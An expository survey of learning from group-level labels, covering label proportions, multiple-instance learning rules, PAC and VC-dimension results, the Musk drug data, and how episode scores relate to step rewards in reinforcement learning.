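# Learning from Label Proportions, Multiple-Instance Learning and Step Rewards from Episode Scores

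## Labels that belong to groups instead of single examples

In supervised learning, a program learns to predict labels from examples that already have them, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", or loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted". In some problems, however, only groups of examples have labels. An election office publishes a district's vote shares but not the individual ballots. A pathologist marks a tissue slide as cancerous without outlining the tumour. A chess program receives the result of a game but no scores for the individual moves. Anyone who wants to know about a single voter, patch of tissue or move has to infer its label from the group's label.

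How hard that is depends a good deal on the form of the group label. Take four examples with hidden labels 1, 0, 0, 1, where 1 means positive. There are 16 ways to label four examples with zeros and ones, and the group label rules some of them out:

| What the learner sees | Value here | Labellings that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the labels | 2 | 6 of 16 |
| Proportion of positives | 0.5 | 6 of 16 |
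| Is any example positive? | yes | 15 of 16 |

The sum and the proportion carry the same information if the learner knows the size of the group. The any-positive label, "yes", rules out only 0, 0, 0, 0. If all four labels had been 0, the learner could have inferred every one of them from the answer "no".

Learning is possible because the learner also sees the features of every example (the pixels of a patch, the age and address of a voter) and looks for one classifier that fits many groups at once. Suppose a second group consists of four examples that look like the first and fourth of the original group, and its sum is 4. The labelling 1, 0, 0, 1 is now much more plausible for the original group than the other five. But more groups do not always help. In *On Learning from Label Proportions*, Yu, Choromanski and colleagues (2014) describe the extreme case in which every group is exactly half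 positive. A classifier that gets every label backwards, answering 0, 1, 1, 0 for the original group when the true labels are 1, 0, 0, 1, would still match all the proportions.

### Terms

An *instance* is a single example whose own label the learner does not observe. A *bag* is a group of instances that shares one observed label, and the *bag size*, $k$, is the number of instances in it. The *aggregation rule* is the function that turns the hidden labels into the bag label. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Aggregate Observations*, write it as

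$$Y = T(y_1, \dots, y_k)$$

and fit a long list of problems into this form. $T$ can be a sum, a mean or a maximum, and it can also report whether two instances belong to the same class or which of two has the larger value. Any such $T$ lumps together all the label sequences that produce the same $Y$, as the table above does with 6 sequences in one case and 15 in another. The coarser the lumping, the less the learner can hope to tell apart.

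*Learning from label proportions* (LLP) means training a classifier for single instances when only the fraction of each class in each bag is known. For a bag of $k$ instances with labels 0 and 1, the bag label is $\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i y_i$. A common method is proportion matching, which *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (2026) describes as averaging the classifier's predictions over a bag and training the classifier so that this average approaches $\alpha$.

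*Multiple-instance learning* (MIL) means learning when each bag has a single label that some aggregation rule produces from its instances. The standard choice is the *any-positive rule*: a bag is positive exactly when at least one instance in it is positive, or $Y = \max(y_1, \dots, y_k)$. For example, a keychain is a bag whose instances are keys, and it is useful if one of them opens the door. Foulds and Frank use this example in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions* and warn that the rule is asymmetric. Swapping the names "positive" and "negative" gives a different rule, so one has to say which label counts as positive. They also note that the 1997 paper that introduced the term built the any-positive rule into the definition, while many later authors use "multiple-instance learning" for other rules as well.

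Finally, *instance risk* is the expected error on single instances,

$$L(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(x), y)\big],$$

where $h$ is the classifier, $x$ a fresh instance, $y$ its true label and $\ell$ a measure of how bad a wrong prediction is. The learner cannot compute this average directly from bags, because it never sees $y$. It is still the number that counts whenever someone is going to use the predictions one instance at a time.

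### Why labels come in groups

Privacy is one reason that labels are available only for groups. Advertisers want to know which showings of an ad led to a purchase, but Apple's reporting system, SKAN, reports purchases only in aggregate over several showings. *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues, 2023) uses this as a leading example, along with a similar interface that Google proposed for Chrome and Android. The Google example is now out of date. Google's *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* lists the Attribution Reporting API and Private Aggregation among the technologies the company is retiring, citing low adoption.

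Labels are sometimes aggregated to protect privacy, but a method that recovers individual labels from proportions undoes part of that protection. Yu and colleagues warned in 2014 that published proportions, combined with attributes that are easy to buy or collect, may expose sensitive facts about individuals. In *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*, Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025) treat bag size as a way to balance usefulness against privacy, but concede that aggregation alone is not differentially private, meaning it lacks the formal guarantee that limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person.

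Ballots are secret, so election results are available only as group totals. A campaign can see each district's result and the composition of its electorate, and wants to predict a single voter's preference. Health statistics by postal area have the same structure.

Medical researchers use group labels mostly because a hospital archive holds a diagnosis for each patient, while marking the diseased region in each image takes a specialist's time. The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) describes diagnostic programs that learn from such archives. With whole-slide images (very large scans of tissue), the slide is the bag and the small patches cut from it are the instances.

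Expert time is also scarce for grading long pieces of reasoning or long series of decisions. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) contrasts *outcome supervision*, which labels only the final result of each series of steps, with *process supervision*, which labels every step. Process supervision requires a human expert to check every step of every series, or a formal verifier to check each inference. Checking whether the final answer is right takes far less work.

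### Episodes as bags

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with series of decisions. At each step an agent observes a *state*, such as the position on a chessboard, and chooses an *action*, after which the environment moves to a new state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, with $H$ steps. Each step has a numerical *reward*, and the *return* is the total over the episode:

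$$R = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h).$$

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that many data sets record only an overall outcome, such as whether a task succeeded, a proof was acceptable or a patient recovered. Most theory assumes instead that the learner sees the reward after every action.

An episode with only a total score is a bag with a sum label. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, state the match explicitly:

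| Learning from bags | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Bag | Episode |
| Instance | Step (a state and the action taken in it) |
| Hidden instance label | Reward of the step |
| Sum label | Return |
| Bag size $k$ | Number of steps $H$ |

A four-step episode with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 has return 2, and a learner given only the return faces the same problem as in the first row of the earlier table. Early and colleagues fit a reward model by minimising the squared difference between the observed return and the sum of the predicted rewards, which is proportion matching with a total in place of a fraction. The bag can also be shorter than an episode. In *EBaReT* (2025), a method for automated bidding on advertisements, several consecutive steps form a "reward bag", and their predicted rewards must add up to the bag's total.

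Other episodes end with only a right-or-wrong label, such as when a language model writes out a solution to a mathematics problem. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a solution is wrong if and only if some step in it is wrong. This is the any-positive rule with errors as the positives. The choice of errors matters because the rule is asymmetric, as Foulds and Frank point out. If correct steps were the positives, a solution with just one correct step would count as correct.

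Ren and Xie write the same rule from the side of success. Let $r_h = 1$ if step $h$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The episode succeeds only if every step does, so its outcome is the product of the $r_h$. Writing $y_h = 1 - r_h$ for an error gives

$$\prod_{h=1}^{H} r_h = 1 - \max(y_1, \dots, y_H).$$

A step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake is hard to label. Jia and colleagues avoid the question by labelling prefixes, meaning the solution up to and including a given step. A prefix is positive if it contains an error. Once a prefix is positive, all longer ones are too, so a four-step solution whose first error is in step 2 has the labels 0, 1, 1, 1. A wrong four-step solution therefore has 4 possible label sequences, one for each place where the first error could be, instead of the 15 that are possible when each step is labelled separately.

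The any-positive rule fits exactly when labels are based on whether the reasoning is correct. Jia and colleagues train on whether the final answer is correct, and the rule is only approximate there because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer.

In robotics, *PPGuide* (2026) applies multiple-instance learning to recorded trajectories to mark chunks of observation and action as relevant to success, relevant to failure, or irrelevant.

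### Predicting bags, predicting instances and choosing actions

Someone with bag labels may want any of three things. A health authority planning clinics may only need the disease rate of an area, which is a prediction about bags. A doctor looking for the tumour on a slide needs predictions about instances. Someone training an agent wants good actions and uses learned step rewards only to get them. A model that is good at one of these tasks is not necessarily good at another, and this holds in every direction that researchers have looked at.

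Under the any-positive rule, a classifier can be accurate on instances but not on bags. In their survey, Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of a classifier that raises one false alarm in every negative bag of 100 instances. It labels 99% of the instances in those bags correctly but gets every negative bag wrong. The reverse can also happen, because the classifier needs to find only one positive instance in a positive bag. It can miss all the others, or flag several negatives, without affecting its bag accuracy. The survey reports that, in earlier comparisons, the best classifier for bags was rarely the best one for instances.

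The half-positive bags of Yu and colleagues show that a predictor can get every bag's proportion right while mislabeling every instance. This is a worst case. The same paper proves that good proportion predictions imply good instance predictions under additional assumptions, for example when nearly all the instances in most bags share one label. Busa-Fekete and colleagues observed in 2023 that much of the LLP literature has aimed at predicting bags. Its results do not automatically carry over to instance risk.

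The step from instances to actions is less familiar. Consider two steps that always occur together, with true rewards 1 and 0. A model that predicts 0 and 1 is wrong about both. Yet it gives every episode the correct return, so an agent that maximises the predicted return will behave exactly as it should. Bad step labels can be good enough for choosing actions. (Episode totals alone could never have exposed the mistake, either.)

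Accurate rewards can also make training slow. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study language models that learn by reinforcement from a *reward model*, a second model that scores their outputs. Reward models are usually judged by accuracy, the share of output pairs that they rank in the right order. But a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the outputs that the policy, the language model being trained, is likely to produce. The policy then gets almost no signal about how to change. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of these scores to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. For a simplified class of policies, they also construct a perfectly accurate reward model with which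 training is arbitrarily slower than with one that gets almost every pair wrong. Their reward models score whole outputs, not single steps, but the basic difficulty doesn't seem to depend on that.

Early and colleagues found that, on two of five simulated tasks, agents trained on learned rewards did better than agents with access to the true rewards. The learned models also gave the agents a summary of the episode so far, and the agents may have done better because that summary was easier to use than the true one.

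### How steps differ from ordinary instances

Theorems about bags don't apply unchanged to episodes, despite the correspondences in the table, because episodes differ from bags in two ways.

Each state in an episode depends on the one before, so episodes strongly violate the assumptions that some papers make about bags. Zhang and colleagues assume that, given the features, the hidden labels in a bag are independent and each one depends only on its own instance. Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2025) go further and assign instances to bags at random. *SafeMIL* (2025), although it is about learning from recorded behaviour, defines a bag as instances that are "neither dependent nor ordered".

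Rewards may also depend on history. In one task that Early and colleagues designed, an agent earns a reward for entering a treasure zone only if it has already picked up a key elsewhere, but the recorded state contains only the agent's position. The same position and action then earn a reward in one episode and none in another, so no function of a single step can predict both correctly. Solution prefixes also have a problem because the last prefix contains the entire solution, so a model can predict the verdict from it alone and learn nothing about the earlier prefixes.

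Some theoretical results about bags hold even when the instances in a bag are dependent. Yu and colleagues allow arbitrary dependence within a bag in their bound on predicting proportions, and need further assumptions only to go from predicting proportions to predicting instance labels. Zhang and colleagues remark that dependence can even make a bag label more informative, if the learner can exploit it.

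The second difference is that the learner's policy changes which steps occur. A tissue classifier has no influence on the slides that the hospital will scan next year, and the theory of instance risk accordingly assumes that new instances come from the same distribution as the old. Learned step rewards serve to train a new policy, and a new policy goes to new places. Ren and Xie measure the gap with what they call concentrability, or the *coverage coefficient*: the largest ratio between how often the new policy $\pi$ and the data-collecting policy $\mu$ visit the same state and action at the same step,

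$$C(\pi) = \max_{h}\, \sup_{s,a}\, \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)},$$

where $d_h$ is the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $h$. If the old policy made a certain move in 2% of episodes and the new one makes it in 40%, the coefficient is at least 20. If the old policy never made the move, the coefficient is infinite and the data contain no direct evidence about it.

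This also means that the swapped rewards in the example of the two inseparable steps may not stay harmless. They were harmless because the steps always occurred together. If that was only because the old policy took one action after the other, a new policy can take the second action alone and get a predicted reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) develops a way to control the error on whole episodes through the shift at single steps, but it does not remove the shift. The shift also affects evaluation. Razin and colleagues caution that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark may be misleading, because during training the model has to score whatever the current policy produces.

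## Bags that are positive when any instance is (1997 to 2012)

The any-positive rule came into machine learning from drug design. A drug works by binding to a site on a much larger molecule, and how well it binds depends mostly on its shape. But a drug molecule can take many shapes by rotating around its internal bonds, and perhaps only one of them fits the site. A laboratory can measure whether the molecule binds, but not which shape was responsible. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, treated each molecule as a bag and its likely shapes as the instances. The comparison with keys on a keychain also comes from that paper.

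### The Musk data

Their test problem was to predict whether a molecule smells of musk, as judged by human experts. They described each shape by the distance from a central point to the molecule's surface in 162 directions, plus four numbers for the position of an oxygen atom. The Musk 1 data set has 92 molecules (47 musks) with 476 shapes, or about 5 per bag. Musk 2 has 102 molecules (39 musks) with 6,598 shapes, or about 65 per bag. The two sets share 72 molecules.

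The classifiers were *axis-parallel rectangles*, which set lower and upper bounds on each chosen feature. A shape is positive if it lies within all the bounds. This suits the chemistry because a molecule may have to extend far enough in one direction, but not too far in another, to fit a binding site.

The best algorithm, iterated discrimination, starts from a single point and grows a small rectangle until it covers at least one shape of every musk. It then picks the features that help separate musks from non-musks, grows a new rectangle using only those features, and repeats until its choices stop changing. Finally, it widens the bounds, because the tightest rectangle would reject too many new musks. On Musk 1, it discarded at least 140 of the 166 features in the first pass, and in the second pass it chose a different responsible shape for roughly 15 to 25% of the musks.

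Dietterich and colleagues compared it with methods that ignore the bag structure. The table gives the percentage of molecules that each method classified correctly in tenfold cross-validation, where every molecule takes a turn in the test set:

| Method | Uses the bag structure? | Musk 1 | Musk 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated discrimination | yes | 92.4 | 89.2 |
| Smallest rectangle around all shapes of all musks | no | 80.4 | 72.6 |
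| Neural network (backpropagation) | no | 75.0 | 67.7 |
| Decision tree (C4.5) | no | 68.5 | 58.8 |

On Musk 2 the decision tree did worse than always answering "not a musk", which is right 61.8% of the time. False alarms are a large part of the problem. If a classifier wrongly accepts each negative shape with 1% probability, independently of the others, it raises a false alarm on about 5% of non-musks with 5 shapes but 48% of those with 65. On Musk 1 the decision tree misclassified 24 of the 45 non-musks as musks, while iterated discrimination misclassified two.

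The bags explain only part of the gap. The simple rectangle ignores them, as the tree does, but still beats the tree by 12 points on Musk 1 and 14 on Musk 2, so rectangles seem to suit this problem however bags are handled. The data sets are also small, and the researchers chose the settings for iterated discrimination using its cross-validated accuracy on Musk 1. They reused those settings on Musk 2, which makes the second result a better test, though the molecules shared by the two data sets weaken it a little.

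All these accuracies are for whole molecules. Nobody knew which shape of a musk molecule does the binding, so nobody could check the predictions for single shapes. The closest thing to a check was an artificial data set in which only 40 of the 166 features mattered. The algorithm's first rectangle had clearly tighter bounds on those 40 features than on the rest, but the separation was much less clear on the real data.

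### PAC learning

The theorists who took up the problem worked with *PAC learning*, a model that Valiant introduced in 1984. The letters stand for "probably approximately correct". An unknown classifier $c$ from a known class, such as the rectangles, labels examples that come independently from an unknown distribution. Given an error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, the learner has to return a classifier $\hat h$ with

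$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{err}(\hat h) < \varepsilon\big] \ge 1 - \delta,$$

whatever the distribution is and whichever member of the class is the true $c$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, for instance, at least 99 of 100 training samples must lead to a classifier that errs on fewer than 5% of new examples. Learning is *efficient* if the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the size of the problem, which here means the number of features $d$ and the bag size $k$.

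In the multiple-instance version each example is a bag, and the error is the probability of getting a new bag wrong:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{bag}}(h) = \Pr\big[\max_i h(x_i) \ne \max_i c(x_i)\big].$$

This is not the instance risk.

### Independent instances

The first positive theorem needed strong assumptions. Long and Tan (1998), in *PAC Learning Axis-Aligned Rectangles with Respect to Product Distributions from Multiple-Instance Examples*, assumed that all instances in all bags are independent draws from one distribution, and also that the features of an instance are independent of each other (a *product distribution*). Their algorithm learns rectangles in time

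$$O\!\left(\frac{d^5 k^{12}}{\varepsilon^{20}} \log^2 \frac{dk}{\varepsilon\delta}\right).$$

This is polynomial, but doubling the bag size multiplies the main term by 4,096, and halving the error multiplies it by about a million. The musk features also violate the product assumption, because distances measured in neighbouring directions are nearly the same.

*Approximating Hyper-Rectangles* (Auer, Long and Srinivasan, 2000; conference version 1997) removed the assumption about features but kept the one about instances. Its algorithm needs on the order of $d^2k^2/\varepsilon^2$ bags, ignoring logarithmic factors. *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (Blum and Kalai) then reduced this by a factor of $k$, to about $d^2k/\varepsilon^2$ bags.

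A refinement by Auer (1998), in *On Learning from Ambiguous Information*, shows where the information about instances comes from. Every instance in a negative bag is certainly negative, so the negative bags supply a clean sample of negatives. All the bags together supply a sample of instances in general. What remains is to find the overall share of negative instances. If that share is $s$, a bag is negative with probability $q = s^k$, so the learner can estimate $s$ as $q^{1/k}$. With bags of 10, for example, 35% negative bags imply about 90% negative instances. For any feature $j$ and threshold $t$, the learner can now subtract the negatives from the whole:

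$$\Pr[x \text{ positive},\, x_j > t] = \Pr[x_j > t] - q^{1/k}\,\Pr[x_j > t \mid x \text{ negative}].$$

The rectangle's upper bound on feature $j$ lies where this probability falls to zero. The algorithm does not need to identify which instance made a bag positive.

### The reduction to one-sided noise

Blum and Kalai also proved a much more general result that covers many classes besides rectangles. They turn bags into ordinary labelled examples, some with wrong labels, by picking one instance from each bag and giving it the bag's label. Let $p$ be the probability that an instance is positive.

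If the instance is positive, so is the bag, and the label is right. If the instance is negative, the label is wrong whenever at least one of the other $k-1$ instances is positive, which has probability

$$\eta = 1 - (1-p)^{k-1}.$$

Because the instances are independent, $\eta$ is the same for every negative instance, wherever it lies in feature space. Learning theorists call this *one-sided random classification noise*, in which positives always have the right label and each negative has the wrong one with a fixed probability. With $p = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, $\eta$ is 0.61, so positive instances are labeled positive 100% of the time and negative instances 61% of the time. A learner that tolerates such noise can use this difference to tell them apart.

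If the resulting classifier is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon/k$ of instances, the chance that it errs on any of the $k$ instances in a new bag is at most $\varepsilon$, so the bound on bag error is $k$ times the bound on instance error.

When $\eta$ is very close to 1, almost every label is positive and the learner has very little to learn from. A bag is negative with probability $(1-p)^k$. If that probability is below $\varepsilon$, labeling every bag positive is wrong on fewer than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the bags, and the learner can stop. Otherwise, negative instances have the right label at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, and the noise is manageable. Auer's algorithm covers the first case by returning the entire feature space as its rectangle if it receives too few negative bags. That satisfies the definition of PAC learning for bags, although the returned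 classifier labels every instance positive.

Any class that is efficiently learnable with one-sided noise is therefore efficiently learnable from bags of independent instances. According to *On multiple-instance learning of halfspaces* (Diochnos, Sloan and Turán, 2012), these classes include every class that researchers know how to PAC-learn efficiently in the ordinary way.

### Arbitrary bags

The independence assumption fits molecules poorly. Doran and Ray (2016) point out in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions* that each molecule has its own distribution over shapes, so two shapes of one molecule have more in common than shapes of two different molecules. The natural alternative is to allow any distribution over bags, with any dependence between the instances in a bag.

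Auer and colleagues showed that even rectangles are hard to learn from arbitrary bags. If an algorithm could learn them in time polynomial in $d$, $k$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, then RP would equal NP. Fast randomised algorithms would then exist for a large family of problems, including many scheduling and routing problems, that most computer scientists believe have none.

The difficulty comes from logical formulas that consist of several conditions joined by "or", where each condition is a list of requirements joined by "and". Learning such formulas from examples is a famously hard problem, and bags can disguise it. Take the formula "($a$ and $b$) or (not $a$ and $c$)", where each variable is 0 or 1. Turn each setting of the variables into a bag of two instances with six features:

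- one instance has the values of $a, b, c$ in features 1 to 3 and ½ in features 4 to 6;
- the other has ½ in features 1 to 3 and the values of $a, b, c$ in features 4 to 6.

A rectangle can express "$a$ and $b$" through its bounds on features 1 to 3, and "not $a$ and $c$" through its bounds on features 4 to 6. It uses the interval from ½ to 1 to require a 1, and the interval from 0 to ½ to require a 0. Both intervals include the filler value ½. The rectangle then contains one of the two instances exactly when the formula is true, so an algorithm that can learn rectangles from bags like these can learn the formula. The two instances are almost as dependent as instances can be, because they hold copies of the same data in different places.

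Linear classifiers are also hard to fit to bags. Diochnos and colleagues proved that, for every fixed bag size of 3 or more, deciding whether any linear classifier fits a given collection of labelled bags is NP-complete. The same question is easy for single labelled instances. The hardness result does not contradict Blum and Kalai, whose method works only on bags of independent instances and never has to fit an arbitrary collection of bags.

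### How many bags are enough

These hardness results concern computing time. Results on the amount of data needed are much more favorable. In *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, Sabato and Tishby (2011) bounded the number of bags needed for learning, for any bag distribution and any class of instance classifiers with finite *VC dimension*. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the classifiers in a class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on $d$ features, it is $d + 1$. In ordinary PAC learning, the number of examples needed for a given error is roughly proportional to the VC dimension.

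Let $v$ be the VC dimension of the instance classifiers and $v_k$ that of the bag classifiers they produce with bags of at most $k$ instances. Sabato and Tishby proved that

$$v_k \le \max\{16,\; 2v \log_2(2ek)\}.$$

The proof is a counting argument. A set of $m$ bags contains at most $mk$ instances. By a standard result, Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension $v$ can label $mk$ instances in at most $(emk/v)^v$ ways. Once the instances have labels, so do the bags, so there are no more labellings of the bags than of the instances. But if the classifiers can label the $m$ bags in every possible way, there must be $2^m$ labellings, and therefore

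$$2^m \le \left(\frac{emk}{v}\right)^v.$$

Taking logarithms gives a bound on $v_k$ that grows logarithmically with the bag size $k$. For $v = 10$, the bound is about 115 with bags of 10, 162 with bags of 50 and 248 with bags of 1,000. Because $v_k$ is a number of bags, each containing $k$ instances, the number of instances the learner has to process still grows a little faster than $k$.

The argument uses only the fact that instance labels determine the bag label, so the bound holds for every rule that turns binary instance labels into a binary bag label. Sabato and Tishby, and independently Diochnos and colleagues, showed that the logarithm can't be removed in general, since the VC dimension for linear classifiers under the any-positive rule grows in proportion to $d \log k$.

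Many classifiers give each instance a score, and the natural score for a bag is then the maximum over its instances. Sabato and Tishby proved the same bound for the maximum and for all *extensions of monotone Boolean functions*, which are rules built entirely from maxima and minima. The second-highest score in a bag, which suits a rule that requires two positives, is one of these because it is the maximum, over all pairs of instances, of the lower score in the pair. Here $v$ is the VC dimension of the classifiers obtained by comparing the scores with a threshold. The proof works because applying a threshold before or after taking maxima and minima gives the same result. For example, the highest score reaches a threshold exactly when some score does. One can therefore apply the threshold to every instance first and return to the binary case. Averages lack this property, and Sabato and Tishby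 have separate bounds for them that grow with powers of $\log k$.

### From a single-instance learner to a bag learner

The bound on the number of bags does not give a fast algorithm, so Sabato and Tishby returned to the idea of giving each instance its bag's label, this time without assuming that the instances in a bag are independent. In a positive bag, up to $k - 1$ of those labels may be wrong, so their algorithm, MILearn, gives each instance from a positive bag $1/k$ of the weight of an instance from an equally weighted negative bag. An ordinary learner fits a classifier to the weighted instances. MILearn then turns this into a bag classifier by taking the maximum of its outputs over each bag. It compares the bag classifier with the constant answer "positive" on the training bags and returns whichever does better.

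The result may be only slightly better than guessing. If some classifier in the class labels all the bags correctly, and the ordinary learner is accurate enough, the theorem guarantees a weighted training error of at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{8k-4},$$

or 48.7% for bags of 10. *Boosting* turns this small advantage into an accurate classifier. It runs MILearn many times, each time with more weight on the bags that earlier rounds got wrong, and lets the resulting classifiers take a weighted vote. The proof uses $32(2k-1)^2 \ln m$ rounds for $m$ bags, which is about 80,000 for 1,000 bags of 10.

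The ordinary learner must tolerate one-sided errors in any pattern, whereas Blum and Kalai require it to tolerate only random errors. In dependent bags, the negative instances in one region of feature space may almost always share a bag with a positive instance, while those elsewhere rarely do. If this stronger learner is efficient, the whole procedure is efficient in $k$ as well. The hardness result for rectangles still holds, because no known learner of this kind for rectangles is also efficient in $d$.

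Boosting saves time but requires more data. The boosted classifier's error bound implies that the number of bags needed grows roughly as $k^2 \ln k$, where $k$ is the bag size. Going from bags of 10 to bags of 50 multiplies that number by about 42, while the bound on the VC dimension rises by only 40%. The final classifier is also a vote among bag classifiers, so it does not label individual instances.

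### Bags that are nearly all positive

It may seem odd that bags of 50 should need hardly more data than bags of 10, since a "yes" about 50 instances is so much vaguer. Suppose that 10% of instances are positive and that the instances are independent. A bag is negative with probability $q = 0.9^k$, and its label carries $-q \log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss:

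| Bag size $k$ | Probability that the bag is positive | Bits per bag label | Bits per instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.093 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.05 | 0.0009 |

The label of a bag of 50 carries about a twentieth of the information in the label of a bag of 10. This is consistent with the theorem, which bounds the error on bags. A classifier that calls every instance positive is wrong about 90% of the instances, but with bags of 50 it is wrong about only 0.5% of the bags. If the target is a bag error of 1%, this useless classifier meets it, and finding it takes very little information.

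Learning to classify instances requires negative bags, because without one the data are consistent with every instance being positive. On average, it takes about 194 bags of 50 instances to get one negative bag, and about 38,000 bags of 100. So with a fixed share of positives, the number of bags needed to learn anything about instances grows exponentially with bag size, while the number needed to reach a fixed bag error grows only logarithmically.

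Large bags are less of a problem when positives are rare. If the share of positive instances is $1/k$, where $k$ is the bag size, about 37% of bags are negative for any large $k$. In Musk 2, each bag is a molecule and its instances are the molecule's shapes. The average bag has 65 shapes, yet 62% of the molecules are non-musks. If shapes were independent, only about 0.7% of them could be positive to produce that many negative bags.

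When instances depend on each other, even an unlimited supply of bags may not be enough to learn a good instance classifier. Sabato and Tishby warn that bag labels do not in general lead to one, and give the example of bags that all contain one positive and one negative instance. Every bag is positive, so the labels can't distinguish the two kinds of instance. Doran and Ray describe a version that includes negative bags, where the task is to learn what a spoon is from photographs with and without spoons. Every photograph with a spoon also shows a fork, and forks never appear without spoons, so the labels fit "fork" as well as "spoon".

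Doran and Ray solve this by assuming that every negative instance, when it appears, has at least some fixed probability $\gamma > 0$ of being in a negative bag. Under this assumption they prove that instance labels are learnable without independence, the first such result, as far as they know, since Blum and Kalai's. The value of $\gamma$ still matters a great deal in practice. In the example with 10% positives and independent instances, it equals $0.9^{k-1}$, so with bags of 50, a negative instance is in a negative bag about once in 175 appearances.

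## Other rules linking instances to a bag label (1998 to 2018)

The any-positive rule suits drug molecules because a molecule needs only one shape that binds, but it doesn't suit photographs of beaches. Foulds and Frank define a desert as a scene with sand but no water, an ocean as one with water but no sand, and a beach as one with both. If the photograph is the bag and its segments are the instances, no single kind of segment identifies a beach, because sand also appears in deserts and water in oceans.

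A bag's label can also depend on how many instances of a certain kind it contains. The survey by Carbonneau and colleagues gives the example of a traffic jam, which takes many cars. Similarly, if doctors grade a disease by how much tissue it affects, one diseased patch is not enough to determine the grade. The survey also mentions a study that treated all four stages of a chronic lung disease as "positive". The classifier's most common error was to classify mild cases as healthy.

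Negative bags are also less useful in such problems than under the any-positive rule, where they contain only negative instances. A desert photograph is a negative bag for "beach", but it is full of sand, one of the two things the learner has to recognise.

### Noisy-or

The mildest change keeps the any-positive rule but replaces certain labels with probabilities. If instance $i$ is positive with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, then

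$$\Pr(Y = 1) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1 - p_i).$$

This is the *noisy-or* rule. Maron and Lozano-Pérez used it in *A Framework for Multiple-Instance Learning* (1998) to search for a single point $t$ in feature space that represents the positive instances. They set $p_i = \exp(-\lVert x_i - t \rVert^2)$, so an instance close to $t$ is probably positive. The best $t$ is near at least one instance from every positive bag and far from all instances in negative bags. They call this measure Diverse Density because it depends more on how many different bags have an instance near $t$ than on how many instances are near $t$. It correctly classified 88.9% and 82.5% of molecules on the two musk data sets, fewer than iterated discrimination, but without tuning.

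With noisy-or, many small instance probabilities can combine into a large bag probability, which cannot happen with the maximum. Five instances with $p_i = 0.2$ have a maximum of 0.2 but a noisy-or probability of 0.67, and 50 instances with $p_i = 0.05$ reach 0.92. In large bags, a model therefore has to give negative instances probabilities very close to zero. Noisy-or also assumes that instances are independent, so if two patches of a slide overlap, it counts much of the same evidence twice.

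### Rules that count instances

Weidmann, Frank and Pfahringer (2003), in *A Two-Level Learning Method for Generalized Multi-instance Problems*, replaced the single kind of positive instance with several kinds, which they call concepts. Let $n_c$ be the number of instances in the bag that belong to concept $c$. Their three rules are:

| Rule | The bag is positive if, for every concept $c$, | Example |
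|---|---|---|
| Presence | $n_c \ge 1$ | a door with several different locks, and a keychain with a key for each |
| Threshold | $n_c \ge t_c$ | the same door with several copies of each lock, all of which need a key at the same time |
| Count | $t_c \le n_c \le z_c$ | a company in which no department has too few orders or too many |

Each rule includes the previous one as a special case. The any-positive rule is the presence rule with one concept, the presence rule is the threshold rule with every $t_c = 1$, and the threshold rule is the count rule without upper limits. In 2005, Scott and colleagues introduced another extension of the presence rule, which requires only $r$ out of $q$ concepts to be present. Foulds and Frank include it in their review. It cannot require a minimum number of instances per concept, but it can express "any three of these five concepts", which the threshold and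 count rules cannot.

Weidmann and colleagues tested how well a method works when it does not match the rule. They generated artificial bags, trained on 50 positive and 50 negative ones, and tested on 10,000 more. Their method first grows a decision tree on single instances, each with its bag's label. It then counts how many of each bag's instances reach each node of the tree, and trains an ordinary classifier on these counts. They compared it with a support vector machine (a standard classifier) that measures the similarity of two bags by comparing all pairs of instances. With two concepts and no irrelevant features, the support vector machine got 81% of bags right under the presence rule and 84% under the threshold rule, but only 53% under the count rule, where guessing gets 50%. Their method got 100% under the presence and threshold rules and more than 99% under the count rule.

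Foulds and Frank show that comparing all pairs in this way is equivalent to summing the instances' feature vectors and fitting a linear classifier to the total, which probably explains the 53%. The bag's score is then a sum of instance scores, so each additional instance of a concept moves it in the same direction. Bags with too few instances of the concept and bags with too many fall on opposite sides of the positive bags, and no single cut-off can separate the positive bags from both.

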